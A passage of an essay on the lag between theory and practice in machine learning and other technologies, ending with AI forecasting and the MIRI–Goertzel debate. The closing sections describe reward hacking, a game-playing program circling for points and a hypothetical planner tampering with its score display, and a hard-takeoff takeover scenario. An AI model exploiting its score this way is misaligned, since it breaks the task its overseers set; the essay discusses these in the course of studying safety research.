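$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} 2\sqrt{\epsilon_t(1-\epsilon_t)},$$

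where $\epsilon_t$ is the weighted error of the classifier from round $t$. If every $\epsilon_t$ is 0.4, each round multiplies the bound by about 0.98. After 500 rounds it is below 1 in 20,000, so no mistakes are left in a training set of 10,000 examples.

The theoretical guarantee for boosting came about three years before the first experiments, which tested it on character recognition in the early 1990s. But theorists did not foresee how well boosting would generalise. Their first bound on the error for new examples grew with the number of rounds, which suggested that long runs would overfit. Experimenters often found no overfitting after thousands of rounds, and sometimes the error on new examples kept falling after the training error had reached zero.

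Schapire and others then proposed an explanation based on margins, which measure how decisively the vote favours the right answer. Extra rounds of boosting can increase the margins even after no training mistakes remain. Their new bound didn't grow with the number of rounds, but it was too loose to give useful numbers. Leo Breiman also found a classifier that had better margins than another but was less accurate. Tighter bounds followed, but more than a decade later Schapire was still comparing rival explanations in *Explaining AdaBoost*.

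### Support vector machines

A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Vladimir Vapnik devised the linear version in the 1960s, before he and Chervonenkis published their bounds on generalisation. Weston's *Support Vector Machine (and Statistical Learning Theory) Tutorial* describes the method as a product of that theory.

Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, remembers the work as more improvised. She shared an office with Vapnik at Bell Labs. Her husband, Bernhard Boser, decided to program Vapnik's old algorithm in the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley. When it showed some promise, Vapnik suggested adding products of the inputs so the boundary could curve. Guyon proposed a trick from another 1960s algorithm instead. Vapnik resisted because its inventors came from a competing team at his institute in Russia,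 but Boser tried it anyway.

The trick avoids calculating the products. For the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1), multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 5, and squaring that gives 25. Expanding each input into its squares and products, $(x_1^2, \sqrt2\,x_1x_2, x_2^2)$, before multiplying and adding gives the same result, 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. An image of 256 pixels has about 183 million products of four pixels, but the trick needs only 256 multiplications and a fourth power. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik reported good generalisation on character recognition in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (1992). The modern version of the algorithm, which tolerates some misclassified training examples, followed in 1994, according to *Support Vector Machine Software*.

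Theory motivated support vector machines but didn't guarantee that they would generalise. Burges's *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* showed in 1998 that their VC dimension can be infinite, which makes the standard bound as useless for them as it is for AlexNet. Burges knew of several arguments for expecting good results on new examples, but no theory that guaranteed them. Researchers who preferred support vector machines to neural networks in the 1990s for their theory were getting a guarantee that training would not get stuck in a poor solution.

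### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images from random noise, came from physics. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, started from the fact that adding a little noise many times easily destroys a picture. If the steps are small enough, each reverse step has the same mathematical form as the forward one, so a neural network only has to estimate a few quantities per step, such as the average direction in which to move. The team derived a bound to use as the training objective and tested the method on a two-dimensional spiral, short binary sequences and small images.

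Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet shown that such models could produce high-quality samples. In their version the network looks at a noisy image and predicts the noise. For a pixel with value $x_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$, the noisy value is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

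where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 over 1,000 steps. If $x_0$ is 0.8, $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25 and the noise is −0.4, the noisy value is about 0.05. A network that guesses −0.4 has effectively recovered the pixel.

Ho and colleagues got their best pictures by departing from the derivation. When they trained on the derived bound, they scored 13.51 on CIFAR-10, using a measure where lower scores mean generated pictures are more like real ones. When they dropped the bound's weights and counted all noise levels equally, the score improved to 3.17. Training on the derived bound gave slightly better results at assigning high probability to the data, which is what the bound was designed for, but people cared more about picture quality. Theory still helped, because a connection they found to another method had suggested training the network to predict the noise. The simplified objective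 was unstable when the network predicted the average of the reverse step instead.

A year later, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, overtook the leading rival method, partly by testing changes to the network one at a time. Good images thus came about five years after the derivation.

The mathematics behind diffusion models explains how to reverse the noise, but the models' most useful property, producing new images, depends on the network doing this imperfectly. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) explains why a model that learned its task perfectly on a finite set of pictures could only reproduce those pictures. Real models do sometimes copy, but they also produce new images, as *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes. The 2024 paper's explanation is that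 convolutional networks work on small patches, so different parts of a new image can come from different training images.

### Annealing and universal prediction

Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi introduced simulated annealing, a search method based on the slow cooling of metal, in *Optimization by simulated annealing* (1983). The method changes one solution at random and always accepts an improvement. If a change makes the solution worse by $\Delta$, it accepts the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls during the run. For example, the parcel loader would accept a load worth 5 euros less about 61 per cent of the time at a temperature of 10 euros, but less than 1 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 euro.

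This analogy was more useful than the biological ones because it came with an equation. At a fixed temperature, the search settles into exactly the same probability distribution that physicists use for atoms, with cost in place of energy. Natural selection provided a procedure for genetic algorithms, but no comparable equation for how good the best string will be.

In 1984 Stuart and Donald Geman proved that a closely related method reaches the best solution with probability approaching 1 if the temperature at step $k$ stays above $c/\log k$ for a suitable constant $c$. If $c$ is 10 euros, cooling to 1 euro takes about 22,000 steps. Cooling to 25 cents takes $e^{40}$ steps, or about 7,500 years at a million steps per second. Practitioners cool much faster and lose the guarantee. The theory lagged by one year if measured from 1983, or by 14 years if measured from 1970, the date EncycloSearch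 gives for a similar technique.

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964, is an even clearer case of a guarantee that nobody can use. To predict the next bit of a sequence, his method considers every possible computer program and keeps those whose output begins with the bits seen so far. It gives each surviving program of length $\ell$ bits a weight of

$$2^{-\ell}$$

and takes a weighted vote. After 100 alternating bits, a 20-bit program that repeats "01" outweighs a 110-bit program that stores those bits and then prints zeros by a factor of $2^{90}$.

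Solomonoff later proved that if a 1,000-bit program describes the process that generates the sequence, the squared errors of his predictions add up to at most about 347 on average, however long the sequence is. But no computer can carry out the method, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will eventually print the right bits.

In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built an agent that replaced "every program" with a restricted family of models, and it learned simple games, including a small version of Pac-Man. The compression bounds for neural networks also draw on Solomonoff's idea. Neither is the general predictor that the theory describes. After 62 years no one has demonstrated that predictor, so the lag between theory and experiment can't yet be measured.

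### Rahimi and LeCun

The 2017 dispute over alchemy was partly about this history. Rahimi and Benjamin Recht had won their award for a paper on random features for kernel machines, the family that includes support vector machines. In his reply, LeCun listed methods that researchers had once preferred to neural networks, including "provable" convex methods and "1957-style random feature methods", presumably a dig at the winning paper. He compared their choice to looking under a street light for car keys dropped elsewhere.

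LeCun expected theory to come late because he thought theorists naturally choose simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He wrote that blaming the field for lacking a theory was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot. MindBlog (2018) quotes his later remark, "It's not alchemy, it's engineering", and his worry that too much effort on core understanding could slow innovation.

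In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, with controls, of the kind physicists do. They objected to treating a higher benchmark score as an explanation. They weren't asking people to wait for theory, and they denied wanting to slow the pace of invention. Rahimi told LeCun that alchemical approaches "speed us up".

One of their own examples shows why such experiments matter. In their talk, they had cited a training failure that followed a small change in rounding as evidence that gradient descent was fragile. A colleague then found that an ordinary software bug had caused the failure. The change had rounded one of Adam's settings from 0.999 to 1, which led to division by zero.

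LeCun's history is a good argument against banning methods that lack a theory, but not against asking for controlled experiments, because Watt did them. In the 1760s he measured how much steam a model engine used, and found that steam could bring about six times its weight of cold water to the boil. His friend Joseph Black explained that boiling water absorbs a lot of heat without getting hotter. The engine was wasting steam by cooling and reheating its cylinder at every stroke, so Watt moved the cooling to a separate vessel.

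### Engines, aircraft and radios

The table gives conventional dates for the technologies on LeCun's list, followed by two that people often cite against him.

| Technology | First working version | A relevant theory | Theory lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope | 1608 | Kepler's account of its lenses, 1611 | 3 years |
| Steam engine | 1712 | Carnot on the limits of heat engines, 1824 | 112 years |
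| Aeroplane | 1903 | Prandtl's theory of wings, 1918 | 15 years |
| Radio | 1895 | Maxwell's electromagnetic waves, 1865 | −30 years |
| Stored-program computer | 1948 | Turing's universal machine, 1936 | −12 years |
| Nuclear reactor | 1942 | Explanation of fission, 1939 | −3 years |
| Transistor | 1947 | Wilson's theory of semiconductors, 1931 | −16 years |

The steam engine is LeCun's best example. Thomas Newcomen's engine relied on air pressure, which natural philosophers had studied since the 1640s, but nobody had a theory of how much work heat can do. In its later form, Carnot's result limits the efficiency of an engine to

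$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}},$$

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C allow at most 19 per cent. Newcomen's engines achieved less than 1 per cent, so builders could improve them greatly by removing obvious waste, without knowing where the limit was. Later the order reversed. Rudolf Diesel designed his engine from thermodynamic theory in 1893, although he had to abandon part of the theoretical cycle before he had a successful engine in 1897.

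Aviation is a mixed case. The Wright brothers flew without a theory that could calculate a wing's lift from its shape, but they had a formula and published tables. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wings. They also found that a standard number in the formula should have been about 0.0033, not 0.005, so a wing designed with the old number would have a third less lift than expected. Wilhelm Kutta published a calculation of lift for a curved wing in 1902, but the Wrights apparently didn't know about it. The lag for aviation is −1 or 15 years, depending on whether a theory they didn't use counts.

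LeCun is right that radio and data communication came before information theory, by about 50 years. But radio also came after the theory of electromagnetic waves, and Heinrich Hertz knew from that theory what to look for when he produced the waves in the 1880s. The computer can also be counted either way, since it came before computer science was a university subject but after Turing's paper on what computers can do.

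Even where physics came first, it didn't explain everything the builders achieved. In 1901 Guglielmo Marconi reported receiving a signal across the Atlantic, although radio waves travel in straight lines and the Earth is curved. The next year, physicists suggested that a layer in the upper atmosphere reflected the waves, and they confirmed the layer's existence in the 1920s.

At Bell Labs in 1945, William Shockley calculated that an electric field should control the current through a piece of semiconductor, but the device he tried showed no measurable effect. John Bardeen proposed that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field. While investigating this, he and Walter Brattain made a working transistor of a different design in 1947. Shockley then worked out another design on paper, which Bell Labs built a few years later.

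The nuclear reactor followed its theory more closely. A chain reaction sustains itself if each fission causes, on average, at least one more. Enrico Fermi's group measured this average in smaller piles of uranium and graphite and used it to predict the size at which a full pile would start. The pile in Chicago started on 2 December 1942, with an average of about 1.0006. But the first large production reactor shut down unexpectedly in 1944 because one of its waste products absorbed neutrons. It could run at full power only because engineers had left room for more fuel than the physicists had asked for.

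### What separates the two groups

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that experiment can proceed independently of theory. Experimenters often investigate something because it is striking or useful, with no theory to test. In his account of the steam engine, invention gradually led to theory. He accepted that theory sometimes comes first, and that theory and experiment sometimes develop separately and happen to meet. His view fits these cases better than LeCun's "almost always", but it gives no way to predict which order will occur.

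How easy it is to run trials may help explain whether theory or practice comes first. Anyone with a computer can try another mutation rate, but nobody could assemble piles of scarce uranium at random until one worked, so it was worth calculating first. Easy trials allow practice to get ahead of theory but don't ensure that it will, since boosting and support vector machines were also easy to test and theory still came first.

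It also matters whether failure is visible. The builder of an underpowered engine or a glider that won't lift can see that something is wrong, but someone using a broken cipher may notice nothing while an enemy reads every message. Trial and error therefore works badly in cryptography. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares machine learning with cryptography before Claude Shannon's work and the public-key system of Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, and likens that earlier cryptography to alchemy.

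Complexity probably explains more of the difference within AI. In the successful cases, theorists produced a method by analysing a simple structure around a complicated component they didn't need to explain. Boosting theory assumes a weak learner without specifying how it works. The derivation of diffusion models covers a noise process that the designers chose for its simplicity, and leaves the hard estimation to a neural network. Support vector machines leave the choice of similarity measure to the user. Deep learning theorists are trying to explain the complicated component itself.

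A theory can arrive early and still be about the wrong object. Maxwell's equations describe the waves that a radio sends, but Solomonoff's theorem describes a predictor that can't exist, and the annealing theorem describes a cooling schedule that nobody uses. The schema theorem, which counts copies of a pattern, had a similar fault. However, it is often clear only afterwards whether a theory concerns the right object. In 2015, for example, it would have been reasonable to think that the theory behind diffusion models was about the wrong object, as Solomonoff's was.

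These four factors have little statistical support, because they rest on only twelve cases, five from AI and seven from other technologies. Even if the twelve were a random sample and practice had come first in six of them, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of cases where practice came first would run from 21 to 79 per cent.

These cases are far from a random sample. LeCun chose his examples to support his argument, and people cite the transistor and the reactor to rebut it. Boosting and support vector machines both came out of statistical learning theory, so they are hardly independent cases. Most failures are also missing. Solomonoff's theory is well known even without a working system, but other theories that failed to produce one are hard to find, and so are machines that people tinkered with and abandoned.

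In a better study, researchers would choose the cases before looking at the dates, for example by taking every method in an old textbook or every project that one agency funded in a given year. Two people could then independently date the demonstrations and theories and compare their answers. The list of funded projects would be more informative because it would include ideas that failed.

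## What the pattern implies for forecasting AI

Deep learning shows that people don't always have to understand a thing before they can build it. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest even though nobody could explain why it generalised. This undermines forecasters' common argument that a capability must be far off because nobody understands how to produce it.

The argument also assumes that understanding will take a long time. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Nobody knew how to do it then, and the builders of the first reactor did need the physics. But physicists explained fission within six years, and Fermi's team started that reactor nine years after Rutherford's remark.

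Not understanding how a machine would work is still some evidence that it will take longer to build. That evidence is weak if builders can easily measure success and their method keeps improving, but much stronger if nobody can measure success or if each trial takes years. A complete theory doesn't mean that the machine is near either, as Solomonoff's predictor shows.

### The theorems about perceptrons

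A theorem about a method's limits looks like a safer basis for a forecast. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, studied a machine that looks at a grid of black and white points, which they called a retina. A layer of fixed units computes simple facts about the picture $X$. Each unit $\varphi$ produces 1 or 0, and the output unit takes a weighted vote:

$$\psi(X) = 1 \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \sum_{\varphi} \alpha_\varphi\,\varphi(X) > \theta.$$

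Training changes only the weights $\alpha_\varphi$ and the threshold $\theta$. A unit that received the whole picture might be able to recognise a property by itself, so Minsky and Papert limited each unit's input. Some of their theorems limit the number of points, and others limit the distance between them. The order of a property is the smallest limit on the number of points per unit that still lets the machine recognise it. Convexity has an order of at most three, however large the retina is, because a figure is convex unless a white point lies between two black ones, and a unit can check three points.

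Parity, which means determining whether the number of black points is odd, is much harder. With two points, it is the "exclusive or" function. Suppose each unit depends on one point. The output must be 0 when both points are white, so $\theta$ is at least 0. It must be 1 when only one point is black, so each weight must exceed $\theta$. The sum of the weights then also exceeds $\theta$, so the machine wrongly outputs 1 when both points are black. A third unit that turns on only when both points are black can fix this if its weight is −2, the other two weights are 1 and the threshold is 0.5.

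Minsky and Papert proved that to compute parity, meaning whether the number of black points is odd, at least one unit must be connected to all $n$ points. They rewrote every unit as a combination of simpler ones that check whether certain points are all black, then averaged the weights over all rearrangements of the points, so that the weighted sum depends only on the number of black points, $t$. If no unit is connected to more than $k$ points, this sum is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $k$. For parity, the sum must be above the threshold when $t$ is odd and below it when $t$ is even, so it crosses the threshold $n$ times as $t$ goes from 0 to $n$, which requires a degree of at least $n$. Rosenblatt's Mark I had 400 points, but according to Olazaran, each of its units received at most 40 connections.

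The other famous result concerns connectedness, or whether all the black points belong to one object. The proof for units of limited width needs only four figures. Each has three long horizontal bars, one above another, with a short vertical piece at each end joining the middle bar to either the top or bottom bar. If the two pieces go to different bars, the figure is connected. If both go up, the bottom bar is separate, and if both go down, the top bar is separate.

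Suppose no unit is wide enough to cover both ends. With both pieces up, the weighted sum must be below the threshold. Moving either piece down on its own must raise the sum above the threshold. If the sum starts 1 below the threshold and each move adds 2, making both moves leaves it 3 above. The machine then classifies the figure as connected, although the top bar has come loose.

The proof is much harder when the limit is on the number of points each unit can take input from. Most of the analysis in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* serves to show that connectedness has no finite order. To detect connectedness on a retina of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron would need units that each take input from many hundreds of points.

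Minsky and Papert also objected to the training guarantee for perceptrons. They thought a promise of eventual success was empty without an estimate of the time required, since a machine with finitely many settings can find the right one by trying them all. They showed that training time on some geometric tasks can grow faster than exponentially with the size of the retina.

### From the theorems to a forecast

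These theorems cover machines with one layer of adjustable weights and restricted units in front of it. For networks with several trainable layers, Minsky and Papert had only what they called an intuitive judgement that the extension would be "sterile". In a 1971 report to their funders, they wrote that virtually nothing was known about what networks could compute when their first-layer units were themselves weighted votes, but that they expected little more than from a low-order perceptron.

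This was far too pessimistic for parity. A network with 400 middle units can compute the parity of 400 points if unit $k$ turns on when at least $k$ points are black, and the units' output weights alternate between +1 and −1, starting with +1. With $t$ black points, the first $t$ units are on, and their weights add up to 1 if $t$ is odd and 0 if it is even. The network doesn't contradict the theorem, because every unit receives input from the whole retina, but each unit only has to count black points.

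That construction shows that good weights exist, but not that a network can learn them. Backpropagation later made this possible on small problems, and in 1986 Rumelhart and his colleagues wrote that the pessimism about multilayer machines had been misplaced. LeCun's 1989 digit reader started with units that each took input from a small patch, like those in the connectedness proof, but the proof didn't apply to it because its later layers combined the patches. Reading a postcode also doesn't require deciding whether a long, winding figure is connected.

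A commenter posting under Minsky's name on the web forum LessWrong later defended the book. He pointed out, fairly, that backpropagation refutes none of the theorems, because nearly all of them concern whether suitable weights exist. But he claimed that even a multilayer network can't recognise connectedness unless it has about as many layers as the retina has points, though he admitted he had no decent proof.

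This claim is wrong. A network can first compute which black points touch, then which are connected by a path of up to two steps, then four, then eight. Each doubling takes two layers, and 14 doublings are enough for 10,000 points, so the network needs about 30 layers rather than 10,000. It would be huge, with about $10^{12}$ units for each doubling, and there is no reason to expect training to find it. Still, its size grows roughly as the cube of the number of points, not exponentially.

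A theorem about limits supports a forecast only if it covers the machines people will build and a task they need, and if the limit has no easy workaround. Language models have revived the question of connectedness. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a Transformer that answers immediately can't always tell whether two points in a network are connected. Their proof depends on a widely believed but unproved assumption about computation. They also showed that the limit disappears if the model can write out enough intermediate steps, which people were already asking language models to do.

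### How much harm the book did

Many people blame *Perceptrons* for the decline of neural networks. The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* reports that the book caused most researchers to neglect the field. The article also gets the theorem wrong. It says a perceptron cannot compute the ordinary "or" function, which a perceptron computes easily.

Olazaran's interviews suggest that the decline began earlier. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford and another group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) both turned away from neural networks in the mid-1960s, a few years before the book Minsky co-wrote, so the book didn't drive them out. Neither group had found a general way to train more than one layer. Widrow recalled that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". He moved on to adaptive filters, and engineers later used the training rule he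 had developed with Marcian Hoff to cancel echoes on telephone lines. The SRI group hired a former student of Minsky's, learned the programming language LISP and built Shakey, a mobile robot. Minsky had also been a consultant there, and Olazaran thinks he probably influenced the change.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes the belief that researchers had to abandon neural networks to the rise of symbolic AI, which had its own funding and authority structure. Olazaran sees the 1980s revival as further evidence that the proofs had always been open to other interpretations.

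In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted that some hostility was behind the research. He and Minsky had thought misleading attempts at practical applications were wasting money and effort. But he insisted that more than half of their book was about what perceptrons can do. As he saw it, they had asked what networks were good for, and readers who wanted to know whether networks were good took the answer as a no.

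The book probably did less damage than its reputation suggests, but it's hard to be sure because interviews with people who left the field by 1966 can't show how many others stayed out of it after 1969.

### Toy problems and bigger machines

Papert was just as sceptical of the opposite forecast, that a method which works on toy problems will work on real ones once computers are big enough. His example was a small network from the 1980s that took 2,232 repetitions to learn the exclusive-or function. He wrote that the influential demonstrations of the time could easily have run in 1970, and that no theory showed they would still work at a realistic size. In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, he and Minsky expected gradient descent to fail on large problems because of poor local solutions, huge weights and slow convergence. The optimists turned out to be right about neural networks, although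 Papert was correct that they had no good argument for their forecast.

His suspicion was reasonable, because faster hardware had not made every method work. Chess programs, which search through possible moves, improved as machines got faster, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second. The same approach did badly at Go, where a player has about 250 moves to choose from, compared with about 35 in chess. If a program checks every sequence, a machine 1,000 times as fast lets it look about 1.9 moves further ahead in chess but only 1.25 in Go. Nobody had a good, quick way to score an unfinished Go position either. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave a leading Go program a head start of 29 stones and still won. Go programs reached professional level only after researchers changed the method, adding random playouts in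 2006 and neural networks later.

Genetic programming disappointed people who hoped it would write ordinary software. Koza's group had succeeded with circuits, which a simulator can score by how well they work. An ordinary program is harder to improve in small steps, because changing one instruction often breaks the program completely. In 2015 Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector published 29 test problems for the field, taken from introductory programming material.

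Dominik Sobania and colleagues later found that genetic programming and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant based on a language model, performed about equally well on standard test problems. But genetic programming usually needed many worked examples, took too long and produced bloated code, so the researchers judged it too immature for practical software development. AlphaEvolve does evolve useful programs, but a language model proposes the changes to them.

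Histories of technology mostly leave out such disappointments. Suppose 100 methods work on toy problems, and faster computers make 10 of them practical. If textbooks describe all 10 successes but only 5 of the 90 failures, a reader would conclude that 67 per cent of such methods scale up, when only 10 per cent do. Nobody knows the true share of AI methods that scale, but the success of deep learning is poor evidence that the next small demonstration will. Continued improvement through several large increases in the new method's size would be better evidence.

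### Forecasts from trends

Some forecasters extrapolate without theory, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did for computer hardware in 1998. He estimated that the human retina makes about 10 million simple detections a second and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each, or a billion instructions a second. Because the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the part of the retina that does this work, he put the whole brain at about 100 trillion instructions a second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

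Moravec's forecast of hardware was good. A graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600 can do roughly 80 trillion calculations a second. But he estimated the computation needed to run a brain-sized program, and somebody has to find that program first. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ calculations, which would take a machine of the size Moravec described about 100 years. His estimate gave no way to predict how much computation training would need, or which method would make good use of it.

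Scaling laws have a better record, at least for predicting a model's loss. According to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the company predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The company also predicted its success rate on a set of programming problems. But on a test of whether models judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, earlier models had got worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed that trend. Even a reliable loss curve therefore doesn't show when a particular ability will appear.

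METR, a research organisation, measures something closer to useful work. Its time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

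A forecast depends on which of these rates continues. Getting from 16 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes about 3.4 doublings, or ten months at the faster rate and 22 months at the slower one. A model at that level would still fail half of the tasks of that length.

In March 2026 METR described a correction that lowered its measurements for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours, so the curve is least certain at the end forecasters want to extend.

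Even perfect measurements would leave a problem, because a trend without a theory doesn't include the point where it stops. Compare steady doubling from a horizon of one hour with a curve that eventually levels off at $K$ hours:

$$h_1(n) = 2^n, \qquad h_2(n) = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,2^{-n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the time elapsed, measured in initial doubling times. If $K$ is 1,000, the curves give 16 and 15.8 hours at $n = 4$, a difference of 1.5 per cent, which is much smaller than METR's correction. At $n = 10$ they give 1,024 and 506 hours. A forecaster who chose the wrong curve may already be badly wrong by the time the measurements can clearly distinguish the two.

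Processor clock speeds rose for decades, and Intel expected its Pentium 4 design to reach about 10 gigahertz eventually, but it stopped below 4 because faster chips got too hot. A theory could have helped predict this. Under Robert Dennard's 1974 rules for shrinking transistors, heat stayed under control only if voltage fell along with size, and by the early 2000s leaking current made further voltage reductions difficult. Someone who watched the voltage had a better chance of predicting the stall than someone who watched only the clock speed. For time horizons, nobody knows of a similar quantity to watch. Shortages of electricity or training data could slow the trend, but there is no accepted formula for how much they would reduce what a model can do.

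### Expert forecasts in 2026

Experts also use trends, but they weigh them very differently. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the forecasting group AI Futures estimate that METR's horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, which is between METR's own two figures. At that rate, the horizon would take 14 or 15 months to grow from 16 hours to a month of work.

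*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much longer timelines for a much harder goal, artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median answer was an 80 per cent chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050. The median for superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, is 2047. Combining the experts' two medians gives about a 40 per cent chance of such AI by 2050.

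These forecasts are compatible, since a model could complete month-long programming tasks and still be worse than good professionals in many jobs. But the Institute also reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but it doesn't show by how much, because benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to score, and progress on other work may be slower.

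### Whether AI will shorten the lag

A forecaster might also expect AI systems to work out the missing theory themselves. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web (October 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

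Systems like this could shorten lags caused partly by a shortage of theorists, as the NSGA-II lag probably was. Anyone trying to write Adam's original convergence proof in Lean would have got stuck on the faulty step, which took people four years to find. But a proof checker would have accepted the schema theorem, because its proof is correct, and could not have caught the wrong conclusions people drew from it. Explanations also have to hold up in experiments on real systems, and for the largest language models these are expensive however easy the mathematics becomes.

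AI also speeds up practice. If AI systems invent new methods faster than anyone explains them, the number of unexplained methods will grow even as proofs arrive sooner on average. Past lags between discovery and explanation vary too much to show whether this will happen. The edge of stability was explained within about a year, while the exponents of scaling laws still lack an explanation. Simon and colleagues hope their open problems will be solved within a decade, which is plausible, but the record doesn't show that it is likely.

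## What the pattern implies for research that puts theory first

If people keep inventing methods faster than anyone explains them, somebody has to decide whether to build powerful AI that nobody understands. Theory-first research seeks formal understanding before building, or treats it as a condition of building. The best-known organization doing this research is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. One of its most persistent critics was Ben Goertzel, who was building a general AI system called OpenCog. The Institute had helped to fund OpenCog in 2008, and Goertzel had held the title of director of research at the Institute.

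Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, objected to the belief that building advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably wipe out humanity. He couldn't find a clear argument for it in print, so he put one together from what he had heard and read:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
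- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with only roughly human values would soon drift away from them.
- Once an AI is intelligent enough, it will probably improve itself very quickly, in a "hard takeoff" that nobody can stop.
- Unless its designers have proved it safe, it will then probably not respect people's right to exist.

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, accepted part of the complaint. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he said the belief was common at the Institute but nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. A 2012 summary paper by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon claimed only that an uncontrolled takeoff could destroy everything people value. That is a good reason to do safety research, but a weaker reason to tell everyone else to stop building.

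### The Institute's case

Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser, explained the research programme in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). He agreed that trial and error had produced many useful neural networks. But he wanted much more confidence in a machine smarter than people before anyone tested it in the real world, and he thought testing alone couldn't provide that confidence.

His example came from evolutionary search, which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used in 2002 to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution avoided the capacitors that engineers normally use. It turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, without which it would have failed. A simulation that left out radio waves would have missed this. But the example also supports Goertzel's position, because Bird and Layzell discovered how the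 circuit worked by building and studying it.

Soares chose research problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the task were much easier. For example, even with a computer the size of Jupiter, nobody knows how to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible. Solomonoff's method predicts observations with programs that it treats as black boxes, so it offers no way to count the carbon atoms in a prediction. The machine would also have to keep the same goal after discovering that atoms consist of smaller particles.

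Replacing the diamonds with a score creates another problem. If a physical box displays the score, a search through all possible plans will probably find one that breaks into the box and makes it show the maximum. A milder version of this failure appeared in 2016, when OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game. The boat went round in circles, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. The Institute had been right to expect programs to exploit their scores, but nobody needed its mathematics to notice this failure.

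Soares also gave historical examples of theory coming before practice. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out what computers could do before anyone had built a modern one. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time could play perfect chess, 47 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* adds Judea Pearl's work on inferring causes from data, which engineers later turned into software.

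These examples show that theory can come decades early and still be useful. But Soares picked successes, just as LeCun did. Shannon's method would also play perfect Go, and knowing this did little to help people write a good Go program. MIRI admitted that people seem much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics than at turning mathematics into engineering. Safety research has to begin with the harder step, because somebody must first say precisely what people want from an AI.

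### Goertzel's alternative

Goertzel doubted most of the premises he had listed. He told Muehlhauser that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AI a roughly human-like design and friendly goals, then raise it among people. He thought human values were fairly robust, since they had changed a great deal over time. He also expected progress towards human-level AI to be gradual enough for people to learn from it.

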